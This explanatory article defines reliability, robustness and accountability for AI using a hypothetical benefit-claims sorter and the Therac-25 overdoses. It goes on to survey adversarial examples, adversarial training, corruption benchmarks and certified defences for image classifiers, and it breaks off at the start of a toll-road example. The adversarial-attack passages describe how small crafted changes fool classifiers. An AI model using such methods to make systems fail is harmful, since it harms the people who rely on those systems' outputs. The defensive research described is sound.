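# Robustness, Reliability and Accountability in Trustworthy AI: Definitions and Changing Usage

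## What reliability, robustness and accountability mean

Reliability, robustness and accountability are qualities that engineers, standards bodies and lawmakers expect of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They usually appear together on longer lists, alongside others such as privacy and transparency, and "trustworthy AI" is the policy term for a system that has the qualities on such a list. Reliability and robustness are engineering terms that were applied to ordinary software well before machine learning became the main approach to AI. Accountability has been used for longer in politics, law and moral philosophy, and has a narrower meaning in computer security.

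*Trustworthy AI* (2020) frames the three terms as questions: does the system do the right thing (reliability), how sensitive is its outcome to a change in the input (robustness), and who or what is responsible for the outcome (accountability)? These are fair as a first pass, but nobody could test a product against them. The reliability question doesn't specify how often the system must do the right thing, and the "what" in the accountability question leaves room to blame a machine.

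A system is reliable if it performs as required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. It is robust if it keeps a stated level of performance when its inputs or surroundings change in stated ways. A person or organisation is accountable if they must explain and justify their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Engineers can test a system for reliability and robustness under given conditions, but not for accountability, which is a relation between people or organisations.

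### A system that sorts benefit claims

A hypothetical example shows how the terms differ. A welfare office receives 10,000 housing benefit claims each month, and its software reads each one and marks it for payment or refusal. The office requires the software to sort at least 97% of claims correctly every month for a year. This requirement covers only claims that applicants type into the office's own web form.

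The first version of the software sorts 98 of 100 forms correctly in each of the twelve months, so it is reliable. Then the office starts accepting paper forms scanned at public libraries. Some of the scans are crooked or faint, and the software sorts only 70 of 100 correctly. It is still reliable on the original terms, which didn't cover scans, but it is not robust to scanning.

A second version gets 80 of 100 web forms right, 79 of 100 scans and 81 of 100 phone photographs. Its performance hardly changes from one kind of form to another, so it is robust. But it is unreliable because it performs poorly on all of them, well below 97.

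Let p(c) be the share of claims that the software sorts correctly under conditions c, and let c₀ be the stated conditions. Reliability requires p(c₀) ≥ r in every month of the year, where r is 97%. Robustness to a change d, such as scanning, requires p(c₀) − p(d) ≤ ε, where ε is the largest drop the office will tolerate, say two percentage points. A system can satisfy either inequality without satisfying the other.

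That independence depends on the office's choice to measure robustness against the software's own normal performance. If the office demanded 97 of 100 on every kind of form, the second version would fail on robustness too. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the EU's AI Act, separates robustness *of what* from robustness *to what*. It builds on an account by Freiesleben and Grote, in which a claim of robustness must specify a target (for the claims software, the share of correct decisions), a modifier (scanning), a domain (housing claims) and a tolerance (two points). A buyer learns very little from a claim that leaves these out.

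Scanned forms are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. A claimant who discovers that a certain phrase gets any claim approved is testing the software's adversarial robustness, its robustness to changes chosen by someone who wants it to fail. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) covers both kinds of change with a definition close to the one above, in which a robust model maintains its predictive performance under "specified changes in its input data".

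The line between unreliable and not robust can also move without any change to the software. If the office rewrites its conditions to include scans, the same 70 of 100 now counts as a failure of reliability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that, from a safety standpoint, a model's fragility comes from a poor definition of its operating conditions and the inputs to expect there. Developers of conventional airborne software already treat a lack of robustness as a defect in the requirements. This practice would have caught the scans, since an office can easily ask which forms people will send, but it helps less with changes that nobody thought of.

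### Accuracy, safety and effectiveness

Accuracy is the share of answers a system gets right on some set of cases. A high overall figure can hide a bad month, though people often quote accuracy as if it settled everything else. Suppose the claims software is right 99 times in 100 for eleven months, then 87 times in 100 in December, after the rent rules change. With equal numbers of claims each month, its accuracy over the year is 98%. It still missed the requirement in December, and people who claimed that month were more likely to get a wrong answer.

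Safety means keeping the probability and severity of harm acceptably low, whether or not the system does its task. A version that passed every claim to a human caseworker would be safe in the sense that it would never wrongly refuse anyone, but it would be useless as a sorter. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues in a column for Communications of the ACM that reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict. She gives the example of a gun that is reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert, but equally reliable and no longer safe when fired in a crowded mall. A chemical plant can likewise make its product reliably while polluting the land around it.

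*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, treats "performs correctly" and "fails safely" as separate audits with separate methods. For the claims software, the first audit would count right and wrong decisions. The second would give the software an illegible scan and check whether it sends the form to a caseworker or refuses the claim.

A system is effective if it produces the intended benefit in actual use. The office bought the software so that people entitled to help would get it sooner. If caseworkers distrust it and redo every decision from scratch, nobody gets paid sooner, even if the software sorts accurately. The software quality model in ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It treats accurate results as a capability of the product, while effectiveness belongs to a separate model of outcomes in use.

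### Who answers for a wrong refusal

The office now buys a third version, which sorts 98 of 100 web forms and 97 of 100 scans correctly, so it is both reliable and robust. It still gets at least 200 claims wrong each month, and one of these errors is a refusal that leaves a tenant unable to pay her rent. When she calls, the caseworker tells her that the computer decided. The vendor's licence disclaims liability, and the vendor's programmers say that all software has bugs. Several teams built and configured the system, and none of them thinks the error was theirs.

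In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, found that machine learning heightens all four. To identify what is missing, the paper uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum asks questions, passes judgment and may impose sanctions.

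Cooper and colleagues read Bovens as leaving open who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the welfare office, for example, the director might answer to a benefits tribunal for wrong refusals whenever a claimant appeals. The director need not have caused the error, since a legal system may designate someone for their position, their ability to explain or their ability to pay. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards by which the forum judges, and holds that the accountability relation exists only when every element is present. The director would therefore not be accountable if the tribunal had no rule for telling a wrong refusal from a right one, or if its rulings had no effect.

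*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes the accountability process as starting when the party who is owed an account becomes aware of a failure. In practice, a tenant who gets a form letter and assumes she was not entitled will never start it.

### The engineers' other meaning

Many engineers use "accountability" to mean a property that a computer system can have by itself. NIST, the US standards institute, includes this sense and another in one glossary entry. In one, a person entrusted with equipment is "answerable to proper authority" for its loss or misuse. In the other, accountability is a property which ensures that an entity's actions "may be traced uniquely to that entity". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) uses the second sense. It treats accountability as an attribute of security, which means that the identity of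 whoever performed an operation is available and nobody has tampered with it. The current ISO software quality model, as reproduced by the software-architecture site arc42, also treats accountability as a capability of a product.

In this sense, a program can even check for accountability. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026) collects security properties for two tools that verify communication protocols automatically, and defines accountability as the ability to identify the responsible parties after a breach. One version is a logical formula that rules out any case in which a judge accepts a certificate timestamped after an attacker learned its secret key. The judge in this formula only accepts or rejects certificates, and nobody has to justify anything to it.

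The claims software could pass a test of this kind without helping the tenant. A log might show that version 3 refused her claim at 10:02 on a Tuesday, under a named employee's login, yet nobody would have to give her a reason. "Traceability" is the clearer word for what the log provides. It means having records good enough to establish what a system did, how it was built and who decided what. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) requires records of how the system came about and for what purpose, as well as a log of its operations.

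Records matter to accountability because without them the director could have nothing to tell the tribunal. *Accountability Capture* (2025) states that any record-keeping can support accountability where it helps someone give an account to a forum. But records alone do not settle whether a decision was justified. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, separates that question from how recorded things relate, and only the question of justification can be answered "no". The paper opens with a software pipeline that approved an AI system for release although the field identifying what had been tested was empty in all fourteen evidence records. None of the pipeline's checks flagged the gap.

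### The three as joint goals

Scaramuzza (2025), in *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems*, treats all three as goals to pursue together. This short vision paper outlines a doctoral project at Tilburg University and includes a literature review, one industry case and a small survey of developers. It begins with definitions of robustness and reliability from a dictionary and two well-known programming books. Wilson (2009) had already compared the same three sources in *Quality Matters*, published in a programmers' magazine, and then proposed his own definitions, which make up the last row here.

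| Source | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| *Shorter Oxford English Dictionary* | Strength; resistance to damage or weakening | Deserving reliance or confidence |
| Steve McConnell, *Code Complete* | Continuing to work despite invalid inputs or a stressful environment | Performing requested functions under stated conditions whenever required, with long gaps between failures |
| Bertrand Meyer, *Object-Oriented Software Construction* | Reacting appropriately to abnormal conditions | An umbrella term for correctness and robustness |
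| Wilson | Behaving, in someone's judgment, as stakeholders expect | Behaving robustly over time |

McConnell separates reliability from robustness, much as the working definitions do. Meyer treats robustness as part of reliability, so by his definition the first claims sorter, which can't handle scans, would not count as reliable. Wilson treats robustness as a matter of judgment that nobody can measure, which is hard to reconcile with current practice, since researchers now routinely measure it by altering inputs and counting errors.

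Scaramuzza presents the three sources in order of age, as stages in an evolution. The dates in Wilson's references, 1997 for the edition of Meyer and 2004 for McConnell, do not support this order. The comparison is better evidence of a standing disagreement, which has continued. Like Meyer, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes robustness one dimension of reliability.

Scaramuzza divides the terms differently for AI, with reliability including generalisability and adaptability, and robustness meaning resilience under adversarial conditions. Under this division, the scanned forms are a reliability problem, and only the claimant with the magic phrase tests robustness. Cooper and colleagues count both cases as robustness, which is closer to the working definition. Scaramuzza's comparison of definitions omits accountability, but the paper describes it as clear responsibility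 for a system's behaviour, auditability and some means of recourse when things fail.

The industry case is more informative than the definitions. A European technology lab built a chatbot for education and entertainment on large language models. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and supplies them to the model before it answers. The model's results were inconsistent, so the developers ran the same unit tests repeatedly and added extensive benchmarks, which required considerable money and expertise. They still did not know when performance would be "good enough".

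In the survey, the developers said the system was robust on simple tasks but struggled with more complex datasets. They found reliability hard to measure and learned that robustness alone does not guarantee an accountable deployment. Scaramuzza does not give the number of respondents, and all of them worked on one project, so their answers cannot show how common these problems are.

Still, the developers' question exposes a real gap, because more benchmarks would have given them more scores but no way to decide what score to require. The definition of reliability leaves the same decision open with the words "as required", so somebody has to choose the threshold of 97 in 100. Cooper and colleagues argue similarly that testing for robustness forces developers to state rigorously what they expect of a model. Once developers have written that expectation down, a tribunal or a regulator can hold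 them to it. The chatbot's developers had tests but, as far as the paper records, no agreed threshold and nobody named to set one.

In each of the following cases, from a radiation therapy machine in the 1980s to AI agents in 2026, people had to define reliability, robustness or accountability in a way they could measure or enforce. The cases come from different fields and went wrong in different ways, which makes it easier to see what each definition left out.

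## The Therac-25 accidents and the definitions of dependable computing

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the machine and installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses of radiation to six patients, and three of them died of complications. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

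The danger came from switching between the two kinds of beam. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, which turned it into X-rays, and a filter absorbed much of the energy. A turntable held the parts for both modes. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it reached the patient at almost full strength.

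The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off in that situation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from code for an even older machine.

### Six overdoses

A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200 rads. The doses below are rough estimates, because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different amounts.

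| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Needed skin grafts; minor disability |
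| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of related complications; already had terminal cancer |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned that part of the machine, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". Three months later, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn, and the hospital's staff considered her heating pad among other possible causes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, after the improvement AECL had reported, they did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned.

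The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the cause of the Tyler overdoses by working with the operator to repeat what she had done. She had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up to correct it, and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's bending magnets. It was supposed to check for edits throughout that time, but it checked only while a flag was set, and it cleared the flag after the first of several short delays. An edit made after that changed the screen and moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam settings at X-ray strength, and no part of the program compared the turntable position with the beam settings.

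The console then displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documentation explained only as "dose input 2". It also showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested, because the radiation had saturated the detectors. In March she pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. The second dose hit the patient as he was getting up from the table to find help.

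The last Yakima overdose came from a different fault. During set-up, the program added one to a counter on every pass and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold at most 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The overdose occurred when the operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes.

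### Fault, error and failure

Engineers already had terms for such events. The software glossary of the engineering institute IEEE (1990) defined reliability and robustness much as McConnell's *Code Complete* later did, and its definition of robustness covered invalid inputs and stressful environments. It replaced the 1983 edition, which was in force during the accidents, and stayed current until 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reprinted IEEE definitions for its investigators in its *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology* (1995).

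The more ambitious 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr uses dependability as its umbrella term, meaning the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Its main attributes are reliability (defined as "continuity of correct service"), safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences), availability, integrity and maintainability. Robustness and accountability are secondary attributes that refine the main ones.

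The taxonomy also separates three things that people tend to call "a bug". A fault is the cause, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to trouble, and a failure is the moment when the service itself goes wrong. At Tyler the fault was the code that cleared the flag too early. It had been dormant in the program for years, and a quick correction at the console activated it. The error was the mismatch between the turntable and the beam settings, and the failure was the overdose. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when engineers cannot systematically reproduce the conditions that activate it, and this one qualified: AECL's engineer got the malfunction to appear only after Hager told him to type faster. (For a related reason, researchers who test AI agents now run the same task many times.)

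Distinguishing faults, errors and failures shows where someone could have prevented the accidents. Programmers could have removed the fault, a software check could have caught the error, and an interlock could have kept the error from harming the patient.

Whether the Tyler overdoses were failures of reliability or of robustness depends on the definition. Under IEEE's, they were failures of reliability, since AECL had designed the console for editing and fast typing hardly counts as a stressful environment. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which include operators' mistakes such as the mistyped "x", so under their definition the overdoses were failures of robustness. The label matters because it may affect who is expected to change. AECL's first remedy was aimed at the operators. It sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the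 cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the hazard.

Accountability in the taxonomy's sense would have added little, because the console already had a field for an operator's identity. Investigators lacked a record of what the software had done. When users asked for a printed audit trail, AECL replied that the computer had too little memory for one.

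### What a failure-free record can prove

In March 1983, before any of the accidents, AECL carried out a safety analysis in the form of a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of events that could cause it. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's book *Safeware*, reports that the analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL justified neither number. It explicitly left out any remaining software errors and assumed that computers go wrong only through faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles. The numbers may have been reasonable for hardware, but they did not cover the software fault that killed two people at Tyler.

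AECL did include software in a later analysis, which it made while repairing the machine. According to Leveson and Turner, this analysis used a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every kind of software event, based on the machine's past performance. They compare this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car.

A rate like this belongs to the simplest model of reliability. Suppose that a working system has the same chance of failing in every hour, however long it has already run. Call that rate λ. The probability R(t) that it runs for t hours without failing then shrinks in proportion to itself, dR/dt = −λR, which gives

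R(t) = exp(−λt).

The mean time between failures is the area under this curve, 1/λ, which is 10,000 hours when λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour. The chance that a machine runs that long without failing is only exp(−1), or 37%. If eleven machines each ran for 2,000 hours a year, the chance of a year with no failures among them would be exp(−2.2), or about 11%.

For a machine that gives separate treatments it is often easier to count uses. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n uses in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit p₀, a tester needs a run so long that a system at the limit would survive it at most 5% of the time:

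(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ 3 / p₀.

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956, or roughly 30,000 uses without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,400 uses.

AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the same reasoning, 2,700 hours without a failure would support only a claim of less than one failure in 900 hours. The hospital at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first overdose. If each patient had 30 treatments, that would be more than 15,000 treatments, enough to support a claim of less than one failure in 5,000 treatments.

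No test could have supported the figure of 10⁻¹¹. If it means a probability per treatment, supporting it would take about 300 billion treatments without a failure, or about 1.5 million years for eleven machines each giving 50 treatments a day. *Dependability foundations*, a set of lecture slides on the 2004 taxonomy, also mentions a very small failure rate, 10⁻⁹ in avionics, but as a design target. Engineers have to support such a target with arguments about the design because testing would take too long.

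The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, that the tests resemble real use, and that p is constant from one use to the next. Software does not wear out, so its failure rate depends on how often users activate its faults. The operator at Tyler had become a faster typist with practice. This presumably raised her chance of finishing an edit within eight seconds, and therefore the chance of an overdose, even though nobody had changed the code. Thousands of slower edits were therefore poor evidence of the risk from her faster ones.

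Someone also has to notice and count the failures. In February 1986 AECL told the Yakima hospital that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage", although AECL had learned of the injury at Hamilton seven months earlier.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Leveson lists "confusing reliability with safety" among the causes of the accidents. She argues that the software was highly reliable, because it had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this as proof that it was safe. A single reliability figure counts every failure equally, whether the machine pauses harmlessly or delivers a lethal dose.

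The Therac-20 was less reliable than its users wanted, but its software fault hurt nobody. At the University of Chicago, where students learned on one, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class arrived, whose students made unusual editing mistakes. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Borger experimented with editing sequences and found the same software fault in the Therac-20, where protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner therefore conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system in which software is used, not of the software itself.

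Leveson's description of the Therac-25 as highly reliable needs some qualification, though. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and users complained of underdoses of 10 to 30%. If the required function was to deliver the prescribed dose without interruption, the machine performed it badly. It was reliable only in the narrower sense that it almost never gave a massive overdose. Her argument still holds, since a rare failure can be catastrophic regardless of the common ones. But the common failures also mattered, because operators got used to pressing "P" to continue treatment after harmless malfunctions. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunction messages because so many of them had meant nothing.

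In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions stop a treatment completely, so that operators could not resume by pressing one key. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. Its final repair plan, of July 1987, did require a full stop after any dose-related malfunction, after which operators had to re-enter all the settings. The plan also added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. These changes would interrupt treatments more often and for longer, but they would make an undiscovered software fault much less likely to kill anyone.

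### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Neither AECL nor any regulator gave the first patients an explanation at the time. Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay on four barriers to accountability used the Therac-25 as an example. The case is a good test of all four, partly because some fit it better than others.

Cooper and colleagues summarize "many hands" as the problem of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that many people caused. This barrier applies to the Therac-25 even though one person wrote the code, because concentrating on him would have missed most of what went wrong. The programmer left AECL in 1986, and in one lawsuit none of the employees who testified could describe his education or experience. Others had decided to leave out the interlocks and exclude software from the safety analysis. The quality assurance manager did not know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the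 Therac-20. The FDA had let the machine onto the market through a procedure for products substantially equivalent to existing ones, and the law at the time did not require hospitals to report injuries.

The second barrier is the excuse that bugs are unavoidable. AECL did not use this excuse at first and instead insisted that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner did say that "there will always be another bug", but they concluded that a manufacturer who knows this has even more reason to install something that limits the damage. On this view, bugs are unavoidable but that does not excuse the manufacturer.

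Scapegoating the computer means blaming it as if it were a moral actor. While the accidents were happening, AECL blamed a switch and suggested that Tyler might have an electrical problem, but an independent firm checked and found none. People blamed the software only after Hager's discovery, and according to Leveson and Turner, most accounts before theirs stopped there. They consider such accounts dangerous because a reader who blames the software will fix it and look no further. AECL did something similar in 1986, when it planned repairs around the Tyler fault. It had not yet installed them when the counter at Yakima rolled over.

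Ownership without liability fits the case in part. AECL claimed proprietary rights in the software and would not show users the source code, but it was not free of liability. Patients or their families sued over several of the accidents, and the Marietta and second Yakima cases ended in settlements. A settlement can compensate a family without anyone having to explain what happened, and one suit settled before the lawyers could question the programmer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* places Nissenbaum among the writers who look beyond liability to this kind of explanation, which it calls answerability.

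The FDA was the closest thing to a forum that AECL had to answer to. It declared the machine defective in May 1986, repeatedly sent back AECL's corrective plans, and in February 1987 had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment. But it could act only after it learned of the injuries. Users had to do much of the work of holding AECL to account themselves, by forming a group, sharing information and pressing for hardware changes.

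### What learned systems change

AECL had documented very little of what the software was supposed to do. But it could have written the most important requirement in one sentence: the strong beam must never come on unless the target is in its path. Engineers can build an interlock from that requirement, and an investigator can use it to recognise an error inside the machine before anyone is hurt.

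Many learned systems have no such sentence for their main task. A developer who wants software to recognise cats can't write down which arrangements of pixels are cats, and supplies labelled photographs instead. People can still see that an answer is wrong, so the idea of a failure still applies, but the fault is much harder to find. AECL repaired the Tyler code partly by moving the instruction that cleared the flag, whereas a misidentified cat usually can't be traced to a single line of code. Developers usually train the model again, which may change its answers on other photographs, so the count of failure-free uses has to start over.

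Avižienis and colleagues knew that specifications are likely to contain faults, and that it is generally impossible to fully check a test's assumptions against reality. The Therac-25 console accepted only two kinds of beam, a range of energies and a few editing keys, which limited how far real use could differ from the tests, but testers still missed the effect of typing speed. Nobody can list all the photographs that people will give to an image classifier. Thirty thousand correct answers on pictures from one source are evidence of how the classifier will perform on more pictures from that source, but not of how it will perform when the camera changes or when someone deliberately alters the pixels.

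## Image classifiers and the new meanings of robustness

Researchers who work on image classifiers call both problems, the new camera and the altered pixels, problems of robustness. They took the word from statistics, where George Box introduced it in 1953 (Stigler, 2010, *The Changing History of Robustness*). Many statistical tests assume that data follow a bell curve. Box found that breaking this assumption greatly affects tests that compare the spread of two sets of data, but has much less effect on tests that compare their averages. He later called a procedure robust if its answers are "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions" (Box, 1979, *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*).

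Suppose five people measure a table and write down 99, 100, 100, 101 and, by mistake, 1,000 centimetres. The mistake raises the mean to 280 but leaves the median at 100, so the median is robust to it. In a 1964 paper, Peter Huber worked out what it means for a statistical assumption to be only approximately true. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits that paper with founding the theory of robust statistics. Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, already reviewed several concepts of robustness, along with "minimax" results about procedures that do as well as possible in the worst case.

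### Changes chosen to cause an error

The worst case became a practical concern for image classifiers in 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to the pixels of a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though they looked the same as the originals to a person. These altered images are called adversarial examples.

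The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. The chosen changes also worked on networks they were not designed for. A second small network misclassified 20% of the images made to fool the first, but made no errors on images with random noise about one and a half times as strong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness.

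Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the attack part of the training. Their objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) ∼ D.

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution that such pairs come from. The perturbation δ is a change to the pixels, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. θ is the network's adjustable parameters, L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over all the pairs. The inner part finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each image, and the outer part chooses the parameters that keep this highest loss low on average. In practice, the computer alternates between the two in a procedure called adversarial training. It alters a batch of training images in several small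 steps, each of which raises the loss, then adjusts the network to do better on the altered images.

Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. After ordinary training, their network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under a simpler, single-step attack, and 45.8% under their strongest attack. A score like 45.8% is an upper limit on the true figure, because an image that survives one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

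For that reason, researchers needed a common attack before they could compare defences. They usually use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, which the RobustBench leaderboard also uses to score published models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the reference benchmark. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 98 of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models for changes of up to 8, the newest from 2024. On average, they classified 53% of images correctly under attack. The best model classified 75.3% correctly under attack and 93.6% correctly when the images were unaltered. That is a large improvement on 2017, but even the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of images when an attacker makes barely visible changes.

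### Fog, blur and new cameras

Most images that a classifier gets wrong were not made by an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, complained that "robustness" had often come to mean only adversarial robustness, and built a test for ordinary damage. They applied 15 corruptions, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five strengths each, to test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A classifier's corruption robustness is its average accuracy over such damage, whereas its adversarial robustness is its accuracy in the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur does not make a network robust to others.

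Hendrycks and Dietterich gave each network two scores relative to AlexNet, which gets 100 on both by definition. Lower scores are better. Suppose that fog raises AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% to 80%, and that of a newer network, ResNet-50, from 23.9% to 62%. The first score compares the error rates in fog, 62 against 80, which gives ResNet-50 a 78. The second compares the increases, 38.1 against 36.5 percentage points, which gives it a 104. The fog figures are invented, but ResNet-50's real averages over all 15 corruptions were similar, at 76.7 and 105.0. ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged pictures because it made fewer errors on pictures in general, but the damage increased its error rate at least as much as AlexNet's.

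They also measured whether a network keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while an image changes slightly from one frame to the next. When they gradually rescaled an image, the network ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

Artificial fog only imitates the changes a model meets in use. In a natural distribution shift, the data change because the world does, as when a hospital buys another scanner or a different group of patients arrives. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives the example of a model that graded photographs of the retina as well as certified eye doctors did. In a field study in Thailand, it was unable to grade many of the photographs because the clinics were poorly lit. Engineers can sometimes prepare for a shift like this by varying the training images, but they have to guess what will change.

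Robustness to worst-case attacks is not a safe stand-in for robustness to everything else, as Scher and Trügler (2022) explain in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*. An adversarial test measures the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer, but the risk from accidents also depends on how likely each accident is. Suppose an alarm goes off above a certain temperature. One sensor reads 1 degree below the threshold, and its errors have a standard deviation of half a degree. Another reads 2 degrees below it, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the errors follow a bell curve, each sensor has a 2.3% chance of setting off the alarm by mistake, although the first is twice as close to the threshold. Scher and Trügler therefore want testers to model the likely disturbances separately for each application. Their method does this by sampling,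 which is only practical for inputs with few dimensions, so it does not yet work for photographs.

### A guarantee for a single image

Attacks broke many early defences soon after publication. A certified defence avoids this by proving that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such proofs for large networks by adding noise. Their system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, labels each copy with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label.

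If the most common label has probability at least p_A, and every other label has probability at most p_B, the answer cannot change for any alteration shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog". Then p_A is 0.9, p_B is at most 0.1, and R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker could change one colour value by 163 out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 each, and the answer would still be "dog".

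The proof works because altering the image only moves the cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most "dog" votes when the cloud moves. Even with that classifier, "dog" keeps 61% of the votes after an alteration of length 0.5, and its share falls to half only at length 0.64. The system estimates p_A by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and the user can set that chance in advance.

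On ImageNet, their best system gave correct and certified answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. RobustBench allows an attacker to change every colour value in an ImageNet picture by up to 4 out of 255, which in a full-size picture can add up to an alteration of length 6.1. A guarantee at radius 3 does not cover a change that large, so certified scores and leaderboard scores for ImageNet measure robustness to different sets of alterations.

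### Two classifiers on a toll road

The choice of test can decide which of two products looks more robust. In a hypothetical example, a toll company is choosing between two classifiers that sort vehicles into ten kinds, each with its own charge. It tests both on 100 of each type of picture listed below. All the numbers are invented.

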